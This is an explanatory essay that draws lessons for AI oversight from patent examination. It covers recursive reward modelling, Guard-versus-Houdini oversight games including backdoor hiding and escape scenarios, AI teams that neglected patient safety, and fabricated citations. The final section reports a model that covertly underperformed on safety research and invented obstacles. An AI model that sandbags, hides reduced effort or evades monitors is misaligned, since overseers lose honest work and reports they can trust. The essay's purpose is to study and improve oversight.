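*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes recursive reward modelling, in which weaker agents help a person rate stronger ones. The person first trains a simple agent with her own ratings. That agent helps her rate the work of a second, the second helps her rate a third, and so on. If the third agent writes novels, for example, she can't read every draft, so her helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. She rates the novel from those reports. The method assumes that judging each aspect of a novel is easier than writing one.

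The list of aspects for helpers to check has to be complete. If no helper checks whether the plot contradicts itself, training puts no pressure on the novelist to avoid contradictions. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for what is missing. They leave open whether small mistakes by an early helper grow into larger ones later, or whether training can dampen them.

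The walking stick shows why it can be hard to write a complete list of questions. An overseer could ask one helper whether the shaft was already known, another about the lamp and a third about the pressure switch, and all three would correctly answer yes. But the claim is obvious only if a designer would have thought of combining the parts, and no helper was asked about that. The overseer can add that question to the list, but it is nearly as hard as the one she started with.

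As in a debate, small doubts about many parts can add up to a large doubt about the whole, but a person who combines the answers may notice that one looks odd.

### Chains of increasingly capable overseers

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Engels, Baek and colleagues, estimates how often a chain would succeed in which each AI system checks a slightly stronger one. It models each check as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model has a separate score for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If *G* and *H* are the two players' scores, then

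> chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard 400 points behind wins 9 percent of the time.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against one another. They measured how a model's score in each role rises with its general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a ranking of chatbots by people's votes between their answers. For a chain of checks, they multiplied the Guard's chances of success at each step, because one failure breaks the chain.

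The best number of steps depends on whether the game favours the Guard. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the target system is 800 points more capable than the first trusted one, and that the game gives the Guard a 600-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. With a single check, the Guard is 200 points behind and has a 24 percent chance of success. With two steps, each Guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76 percent of the time, so both succeed 58 percent of the time. Four steps raise the overall chance to 68 percent, but eight lower it to 65 percent because the added chances of failure outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

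If the game favours neither side, splitting oversight into steps lowers the chance of success. A Guard overseeing a system 400 Elo points more capable has a 9 percent chance of succeeding in one step and a 6 percent chance in two.

Engels and colleagues used the same method to estimate the success rate for each game with a 400-point gap in general ability and the best number of steps.

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
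|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers who vote on whom to eliminate | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge to accept the wrong side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program from an auditor | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The debate figure is much higher than the others, but a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time. So none of the four games suggests that a chain would be reliable across a gap that large.

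The exact percentages are less reliable. Engels and colleagues tested only single checks and used those results to calculate how chains of checks would perform, assuming that each step succeeds or fails independently. In the backdoor games they ran, even the strongest Houdinis won barely more than half the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10 percent estimate presumably applies to stronger attackers than any that played. More capable Houdinis were more likely to produce a working flaw but no better at hiding one. The games were also fairly simple, and the models were told to deceive.

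### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

In a newer experiment, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026, *Aligning AI Teams*) compared a single AI agent with a team of agents that divided a job and reviewed one another's parts. The team had one manager and eight programmers, and all the agents ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient.

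The agents had to choose between safety and cost because no program could achieve both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a safe program had to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each. Even with the other 73 discharged at $500 each, the average cost was $1,445 per patient.

Teams of agents chose safety less often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, which was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well the same model behaves alone.

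Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. In each version, the programmer had to revise the work until the reviewer approved it. In some runs they also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, but this worked little better.

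Teams did best when one agent was in charge of the whole program's safety and could change any file, and when the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. These changes brought teams close to the single agent's results on both tasks, except that one model closed only part of the gap on the news recommender.

Teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. In a statistical model of the sepsis runs, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for those three behaviours. This is consistent with each agent leaving the overall result to somebody else, but it isn't proof. The AI system that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it was instructed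 to quote evidence for each one. The link was also weaker for the news recommender.

All the models came from Anthropic, and the goals conflicted by design, so the results may not carry over to other models or to work with a clear right answer. Still, six review arrangements did not reliably do what one agent responsible for the whole could do, at least when that agent also had written requirements.

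### Rechecking a decision and dividing it

The patent office's experience applies most directly to a company that has several reviewers check the same piece of AI work, such as an AI reviewer followed by an engineer who signs off on it. Such a company should recheck approvals as well as refusals, and divide the errors it finds by the number of pieces it rechecked. Otherwise its figures could make its reviews look more accurate than they are, as the patent office's do.

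The comparison is much weaker for recursive oversight, because the patent office doesn't split one judgement among several examiners and then combine their answers. Its reviewers also tend to be more experienced than the people they check, so its records can't show whether an AI system can check one stronger than itself, as each system in a chain of AI overseers must.

The two designs also respond to mistakes in opposite ways. When several reviewers recheck a whole decision, any reviewer who notices a flaw can stop the decision. When a judgement depends on every part or step, one failure can spoil it. If each step has a 5 percent chance of failing, a ten-step chain succeeds only about 60 percent of the time.

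A company could combine the designs by having two reviewers check each step. If their misses are independent, both fail at a given step 0.25 percent of the time, and the ten-step chain succeeds 98 percent of the time. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, the chain succeeds only 77 percent of the time. The company should therefore test for shared blind spots before it builds a long chain.

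## AI tools for examiners and AI-assisted review

A second examiner who reads the same file will probably miss the children's shoe too. A search tool that compares the lighted walking stick with millions of earlier patents might find the shoe in seconds, even if nobody at the office thought to look at footwear. So far the patent office has used AI mostly for searching and for sorting applications, and has left the decisions to examiners. Software companies use AI reviewers in much the same way. The AI lists possible bugs, and an engineer decides which ones to fix.

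### The patent office's tools

Similarity Search, which examiners have had since at least 2022, uses the text of the application as its query, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026). It ranks earlier patent documents by how closely they resemble that text, so examiners don't have to guess which keywords another inventor used. It doesn't use figures, according to *AI Use at the USPTO*, a newsletter from the law firm OBWB. This makes it less useful for mechanical inventions, because a drawing may show a part that the text barely mentions.

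Examiners used one AI search tool almost 850,000 times between March 2024 and February 2025, according to Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025). That is about 95 searches per examiner, when the average examiner issued about 140 office actions a year. Because the office made an AI similarity search compulsory in July 2025, later usage figures can't show whether examiners find it helpful.

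In October 2025 the office also began offering AI searches to applicants. Under the Automated Search Pilot Program, a tool searches US and foreign patent documents before an examiner opens the application, and the office sends the applicant a ranked list of up to ten documents. Applicants don't have to respond, but the office hopes that a discouraging list will lead them to narrow their claims, postpone the examination or drop the application, any of which would save an examiner's time. Applicants had to request the search on the day they filed, and continuations did not qualify, according to Mondaq (2025).

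Few applicants tried the program. It had 3,200 places, but by 16 April 2026 the office had received only 169 petitions and granted 76, even though it had waived the $450 fee in March. IPWatchdog takes this as a sign that lawyers doubt the quality of the results. One lawyer who received a list wrote in a reader comment that three of the ten documents were "at best tangentially relevant" and the other seven were far off. That is only one person's account, and applicants may have had another reason not to take part. An applicant who wants broad claims gains little by asking the patent office to look for documents that count against them, and anyone who does want such a search can hire a private firm.

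The office has since moved on to more ambitious tools. In March 2026 its commissioners said that examiners would get new AI tools for prior art search and pre-examination within weeks, as Robertson (2026), in *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up*, reported. In October the office turned to agents, AI systems that can carry out a series of steps on their own. Graham (2026), in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, reports that the acting commissioner for patents, Barry Schindler, thinks agents could bring a review down to a year, partly because examiners could discuss cases by phone. He seems to expect them to spend some of the saved time talking to applicants. (OBWB notes that an earlier announcement, of a "McConaughey" agent in April 2026, was satire.)

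None of these accounts gives a measured effect on search quality, search time or the number of patents granted. Such an effect would also be hard to estimate from the office's records now, because within a few months the office made the AI search compulsory, raised examiners' quotas and cut their training. Any of these changes could explain a shift in grant rates after 2025.

An easier test doesn't depend on those records. The office's appeal board has cancelled many patents because of documents that the examiner never saw. The office could run its tool on the original applications, limit the search to documents public at the time, and count how often the document that led to the cancellation appears in the first ten or hundred results. Cancelled patents aren't typical, but they are the cases where a better search would have mattered most. The tool would be very useful if it found the document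 in half of these cases, but not if it found it in only 2 percent.

### What examiners say about them

Examiners discuss the tools on a Reddit forum with more than 11,000 members. In *Bureaucratic Backchannel*, Bateyko, Gosciak and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort about 4,000 of the forum's threads, then read the 134 about AI, dating from 2019 to 2025. Examiners complained that similarity search did not reliably find relevant prior art, and some said they rarely used it. Others asked whether the office should fix its slow and failing computer systems before buying more AI.

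Some examiners had tried searching for prior art with chatbots before the office banned them, and got misleading or invented results. Others found the same chatbots useful for writing better search queries. That makes sense, because a bad query wastes a minute, while an unnoticed invented document can do much more harm. The forum's users also asked for AI to do clerical work such as transcribing calls and formatting drafts, which would save time without affecting their decisions.

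Bateyko and colleagues warn that people who post on the forum may not be typical examiners, or examiners at all, and that their posts show only what they say, which may differ from what they do. Unhappy users are also more likely to post than satisfied ones. The complaints don't contradict the high usage figures, since an examiner may run a search that takes seconds and then ignore most of the results. The threads also predate the tools the office introduced in 2026.

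### Rai's case for machine-learning search

The law professor Arti Rai argued for these tools in *Machine Learning at the Patent Office* (2019), before most of them existed. She starts from Frakes and Wasserman's estimate that doubling examiners' hours would cost up to $660 million a year but save more than that. AI search would be an even better deal if it could prevent as many disputes for less money. Rai also cites a 2015 GAO survey in which 67 percent of examiners said they had less time than they needed for prior art searches.

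She describes an older technique, latent semantic analysis, to show why such a search can find documents that keyword searches miss. A program counts which words tend to appear in the same documents. If "gene" and "encode" often occur together, it treats them as parts of one concept, and can then match two documents that share the concept but not the exact words. In principle this would help when an inventor calls a walking stick an "ambulatory support member", provided that the phrase or its parts appear in enough other documents about canes. It would not help with a coined term that nobody else uses, because the program could not count which words appear with it in other documents.

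Rai's comparison with doubled hours overstates the time a search tool would save. A tool that halved the 8 to 10 hours an examiner spends searching would free 4 or 5 hours, whereas doubling his allotment would add 20. He would also still have to write the argument for combining the stick with the shoe. But a good tool might find documents that he would not have found in another 20 hours of keyword searching.

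The patent office worried about explaining its decisions. It said in a 2018 request to software suppliers that tools must be transparent to the public and that "Black box solutions will not be accepted." Rai thinks this went too far, because full transparency would deter companies from supplying their best software and help applicants write applications that the tool handles badly. She also thinks prior art search raises fewer concerns about discrimination and individual rights than, say, software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime.

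She is right about the documents a tool finds. If the tool returns the shoe patent, the examiner can read it and see the switch, so it doesn't matter why the tool ranked it third. But he can't check the documents the tool fails to return. An empty list may mean that the invention is new or that the tool missed the shoe patent, and he can't tell which without another search.

### When the application misleads the tool

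A tool that starts from the application's text relies on words the applicant chose. *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities* (Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal, 2020) studies what happens when that text omits something the tool needs. An applicant may leave it out deliberately.

In one experiment, people searched for prior art that would defeat a patent claim. Some used a machine-learning tool and others used an ordinary keyword tool. Some also received expert guidance. The machine-learning tool favoured documents whose wording resembled the claims. When the most relevant document used different words, people needed knowledge of the field to find it. Familiarity with the type of tool also affected how well they did.

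The walking stick example shows why examiners still need to know the field. If the inventor writes about "gait-synchronised illumination", the tool may return documents about gait analysis. Someone who knows lighting products would recognise that she means a lamp that comes on at each step and search for light-up shoes. An examiner without that knowledge might mistake the tool's ten results for the closest prior art because they share the application's vocabulary.

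The experiment used an earlier generation of tools, and a modern language model could probably translate "gait-synchronised illumination" into plain English. That would solve the simplest version of the problem, but it would not help if the applicant omits what matters, such as the fact that the switch closes under the walker's weight. The same difficulty arises outside patents. An AI reviewer that relies on a programmer's own summary of a change will look hardest where the summary directs it, and if the programmer is another AI system trained to win approval, it may learn to leave the weak parts out of its summaries.

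### Language models as examiners

Researchers have begun to test whether language models could do more of an examiner's job than search. In *PANORAMA*, Lim, Nam and colleagues (2025) collected 8,143 US examination records and scored models separately on picking the relevant documents, finding the right passages, and judging novelty and obviousness. Models were fairly good at the first two tasks but struggled with the third.

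In *PatRe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten models write whole office actions for 480 recent patents. Each patent's history contained several decisions, 1,075 in total, and the models had to make each one from the claims as they stood at the time and the applicant's latest reply. They saw no prior art in one version of the test, the documents from the real case in another, and the results of a keyword search with some of the real documents mixed in in a third. The table shows how often four of the models made the same decision as the examiner.

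| Model | No prior art | Documents from the real case | Search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.4% | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.6% | 49.7% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.2% | 9.7% | 21.8% |

About 45 percent of the real decisions were allowances, so a program that always answered "allow" would have scored almost as well as the best models. The scoring is a little harsh, because a model got no credit for correctly rejecting an application if it wrongly called the rejection final, as Llama often did.

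GPT-5-mini did about as well with no prior art as with exactly the documents that the examiner had used. Its decisions therefore can't have depended much on the evidence, even though nobody can judge whether an invention is new without knowing what came before it. An AI judge gave its office actions between 7.7 and 8.7 out of 10 for clarity and style but only 2.5 to 3.4 for soundness, so a supervisor who skimmed them might not notice anything wrong.

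The models also erred in the opposite direction from hurried examiners. They often rejected applications that the examiner had allowed, citing conflicts with prior art that didn't exist. They missed only 7.6 percent of the obviousness objections that examiners had raised, but they raised many that examiners had not. These results don't show that models would prevent wrong grants, because the test included only applications that eventually became patents.

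All ten models scored higher when they played the applicant answering a rejection than when they played the examiner writing one. The strongest models' scores roughly doubled, and GPT-5-mini averaged 9.2 out of 10 for its replies, against about 5 for its office actions. Half of the models scored only about 20 to 50 percent higher as applicants. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are naturally better at advocacy than at impartial examination. Part of the gap may come from the task, since an applicant responds to problems already listed in the rejection, while an examiner has to find them. The applicants in this set also had unusually good cases, since all of them eventually won. Human experts agreed only moderately with the AI judge, but the gap for the strongest models is too large for this to explain all of it.

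These results provide little evidence about the most capable systems. Wang and colleagues tested small or older models, and the best models of late 2026 are far stronger. The study also measured how often the models agreed with examiners, who make mistakes. If 16 percent of office actions are faulty, as the patent office's audits suggest, a perfect examiner's correct decisions would sometimes be marked wrong. A better test would use decisions that a panel of specialists had checked thoroughly.

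### Who gets the time that AI saves

If AI tools cut the time an examiner needs for an application from 20 hours to 17, he could spend the three saved hours building better obviousness rejections, or the office could cut his allotment to 17 hours and have him examine more applications. The office's statements mostly suggest the second. GAO counts AI search among the office's measures against the backlog, and USPTO's April 2026 announcement about the backlog quotes Squires giving AI tools as one reason he expects shorter waits. But Stanford Law School's *Patent Examiners Lead, Tools Support* (2026) reports that Schindler's talk at Stanford in August was also about using AI to strengthen patent quality.

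The office can reasonably use saved time to shorten the queue, as long as it knows which applications the savings come from. Suppose the tool saves six hours on the half of applications whose closest earlier document uses similar words, and no time on the other half. The average saving is three hours. If the office cuts every allotment from 20 hours to 17, examiners will have three hours too many for the first group and three too few for the second.

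The examiner can move the spare hours to harder cases, since his quota covers his total work, but only if he can recognise which ones are hard. When the tool finds nothing close to the walking stick, the application looks new and therefore easy, though the shoe patent may exist, described in words the tool didn't match. He may therefore spend too little time on the applications that need it most.

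To learn what it gives up by raising quotas, the office could introduce its next AI tool in randomly chosen art units first, and raise quotas in only half of those units. The loss would be visible if examiners who kept the same time per application wrote more obviousness rejections, and those rejections survived appeal. A company that buys an AI code reviewer could do the same by keeping its engineers' review time unchanged for a few months. If it cuts review time when it introduces the tool, it won't be able to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of having less time.

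### Applications written with AI

Applicants have the same technology. A lawyer can use a language model to draft the description, propose claims and answer the examiner's objections. The patent office said in Federal Register guidance (2024) that such tools could lower the cost of applying and help lawyers serve their clients better. Lower costs could also lead to more applications, both from people who would not previously have paid for a lawyer and from companies that want more patents on the same product.

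Filing totals do not yet show a surge in applications, and the office's forecast for fiscal 2027 is slightly below the filings of a few years ago. Filing fees probably help limit the number, since AI does not reduce them. But an applicant can add pages at hardly any cost. If a description grows from 30 pages to 60 and the examiner spends two minutes on each page, the extra pages take one of his 20 hours. Examiners at the old minimum lost about as much time when quotas rose in October 2025.

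Longer descriptions would also make continuations more valuable. The inventor of the lighted stick could ask a model for 200 variations, with motion sensors, tilt sensors and lamps in the handle, and include them in her application. She could then try to claim whichever one a competitor later sold in a continuation. Once published, the variations would also become prior art against everyone else, which would add to what later examiners have to search and limit what later inventors could patent.

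The asymmetry that Wang and colleagues found could matter here too. If AI makes it easy to write a reply to a rejection but not much easier to write a sound one, some applicants who would have given up will reply again. Under patent law, the examiner can charge them for the extra hour only through the fee for continued examination.

The office's rules make the person who files a document responsible for checking it. According to the Copyright Society's summary of the guidance, applicants may use AI to draft documents and have no general duty to disclose it, but they must review what they submit and correct any errors. The summary quotes the office's warning that "Simply relying on the accuracy of an AI tool is not a reasonable inquiry." The rule is sensible, but an examiner can't see how carefully a lawyer has read a draft, and a lawyer who charges less for AI-assisted work has less time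 to read it.

### AI critics and false alarms

AI developers have gone further than the patent office in using AI to criticise work. An early system was OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). To train it, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and then describe each bug as if they had just found it. This gave OpenAI programs whose bugs were already known, which is not true of most real programs.

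On programs with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63 percent of the time. The model also caught more bugs than the reviewers did, but it reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. Models have since become much better at programming, so this result is now historical, but the trade-off between missed bugs and false alarms remains.

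OpenAI later built an AI code reviewer for everyday use by its own engineers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) explains that the developers let the reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Engineers changed their code in response to a little over half of its comments. The share of comments that were correct could be higher or lower, since an engineer may leave a real but minor flaw alone or make a harmless change in response to a mistaken comment. The figure also doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

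A tool that finds fewer bugs can be the better one when engineers have limited time to check its warnings. Suppose, in an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 programs contain a serious bug and that an engineer takes 15 minutes to check a warning. One tool flags 40 of the faulty programs and 280 sound ones. Another flags 30 faulty programs and 30 sound ones. In 15 hours, the engineer can check 60 warnings. That covers all of the second tool's warnings, so she finds 30 bugs. With the first tool, she finds seven or eight if she can't tell which warnings are serious. She would need 80 hours to check all of the first tool's warnings and find all 40 bugs.

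A company should therefore choose its tool based on how much time its reviewers have, not on catch rate alone. The patent office faces the same choice when it decides how many documents a search should return. Ten may leave out the shoe patent, while 300 would give examiners too much to read in the time they have, as applicants do when they submit long lists of prior art.

People can also trust a tool too much. An engineer who would find 80 percent of bugs by herself does worse with a tool that finds 70 percent if she reads only its warnings. One precaution is to have her write down her own concerns before she sees the warnings. An examiner could likewise run a short search of his own before he opens the AI's list, which would also give the office a continuing record of what the tool misses. This takes time, so it may make sense only for important work and a random sample of the rest.

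### The second AI in *In re Mitchell*

Patent lawyer Brian Mitchell found in 2026 that a second AI can add little. He represented Magpul Industries in a lawsuit over two patents on ammunition magazines, and had to submit a chart explaining what ten terms in the patents meant. He supported it with 48 citations, 22 to the patents' descriptions and 26 to the records of their examination. Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that only two of the 48 were real.

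Mitchell told the judge that he had used two "top of the line" AIs. He said he had uploaded the documents, asked the first AI to confirm that the quotations in its draft were verbatim, and then asked it to check its work again. It reported that everything was in order. He then gave the results to the second AI, which "did not catch these errors" and, he said, made things worse.

He corrected the chart within a day of the discovery, and the court did not sanction him. The patent office publicly reprimanded him in July under a settlement in which he accepted that he had broken its rules on competence and diligence, IP Update reports. In the notice, the office warned lawyers that AI can invent passages from a patent's own file as well as court decisions. The failure of the second tool, which Kline (2026) highlights in *In re Mitchell*, is the part of the case that matters most for AI oversight.

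We don't know why the second AI failed. It may have shared a weakness with the first, or it may never have compared the quotations with the documents. Mitchell nominally had four layers of checking, counting the draft itself, but none was a substitute for opening the file. Only two of the 48 citations were real, so looking up any three would have revealed at least one fabrication.

An ordinary text search could also have checked in seconds, without AI, whether each quotation appeared in the documents. It would not have shown whether a real quotation supported his argument, which takes judgement. A company that relies on AI reviewers can likewise use simple programs for whatever they can settle, such as whether a quotation exists or a test passes, and leave the rest to its AI and human reviewers. One lawyer's mistake shows that an AI's statement that it has checked something is not a substitute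 for a record of the check, though it can't show how often a second AI fails.

### A model that held back

Mitchell's tools apparently just made mistakes. OpenAI described a more troubling failure in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Staff had noticed that the company's GPT-6 Astra model sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when it helped with safety research. They gave it matched programming tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research on making models more capable. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16 percent in the others, and it did not say that it was doing less. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

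The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, an open refusal would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

The result comes from research tasks, so it doesn't show that AI reviewers hold back when they check code. But holding back would be easy to hide in a review. Someone may run a bad program that a model wrote and see it fail, whereas a half-hearted review that reports no problems looks the same as a thorough review of sound work. Adding an AI opponent, as in debate, would help only if the opponent didn't hold back too.

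OpenAI found the gap by changing the framing of a task while keeping the task the same, and a company can test an AI reviewer in the same way. The company could plant identical bugs in two sets of programs, tell the reviewer that one set belongs to a safety project and the other to an ordinary product, and compare how many bugs the reviewer reports in each. The test would have to look like normal work, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. It would also miss any reluctance that depends on something the company didn't think to vary.

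Patent examination has a modest precaution against careless reviews that is easier to apply to AI. Examiners record their searches in the application's file, so a colleague can see that whoever allowed the walking stick searched under canes but not under shoes. A company can require a similar record of the tests an AI reviewer ran and the files it opened, take that record from the computer's logs, and have an engineer rerun a few of the tests.
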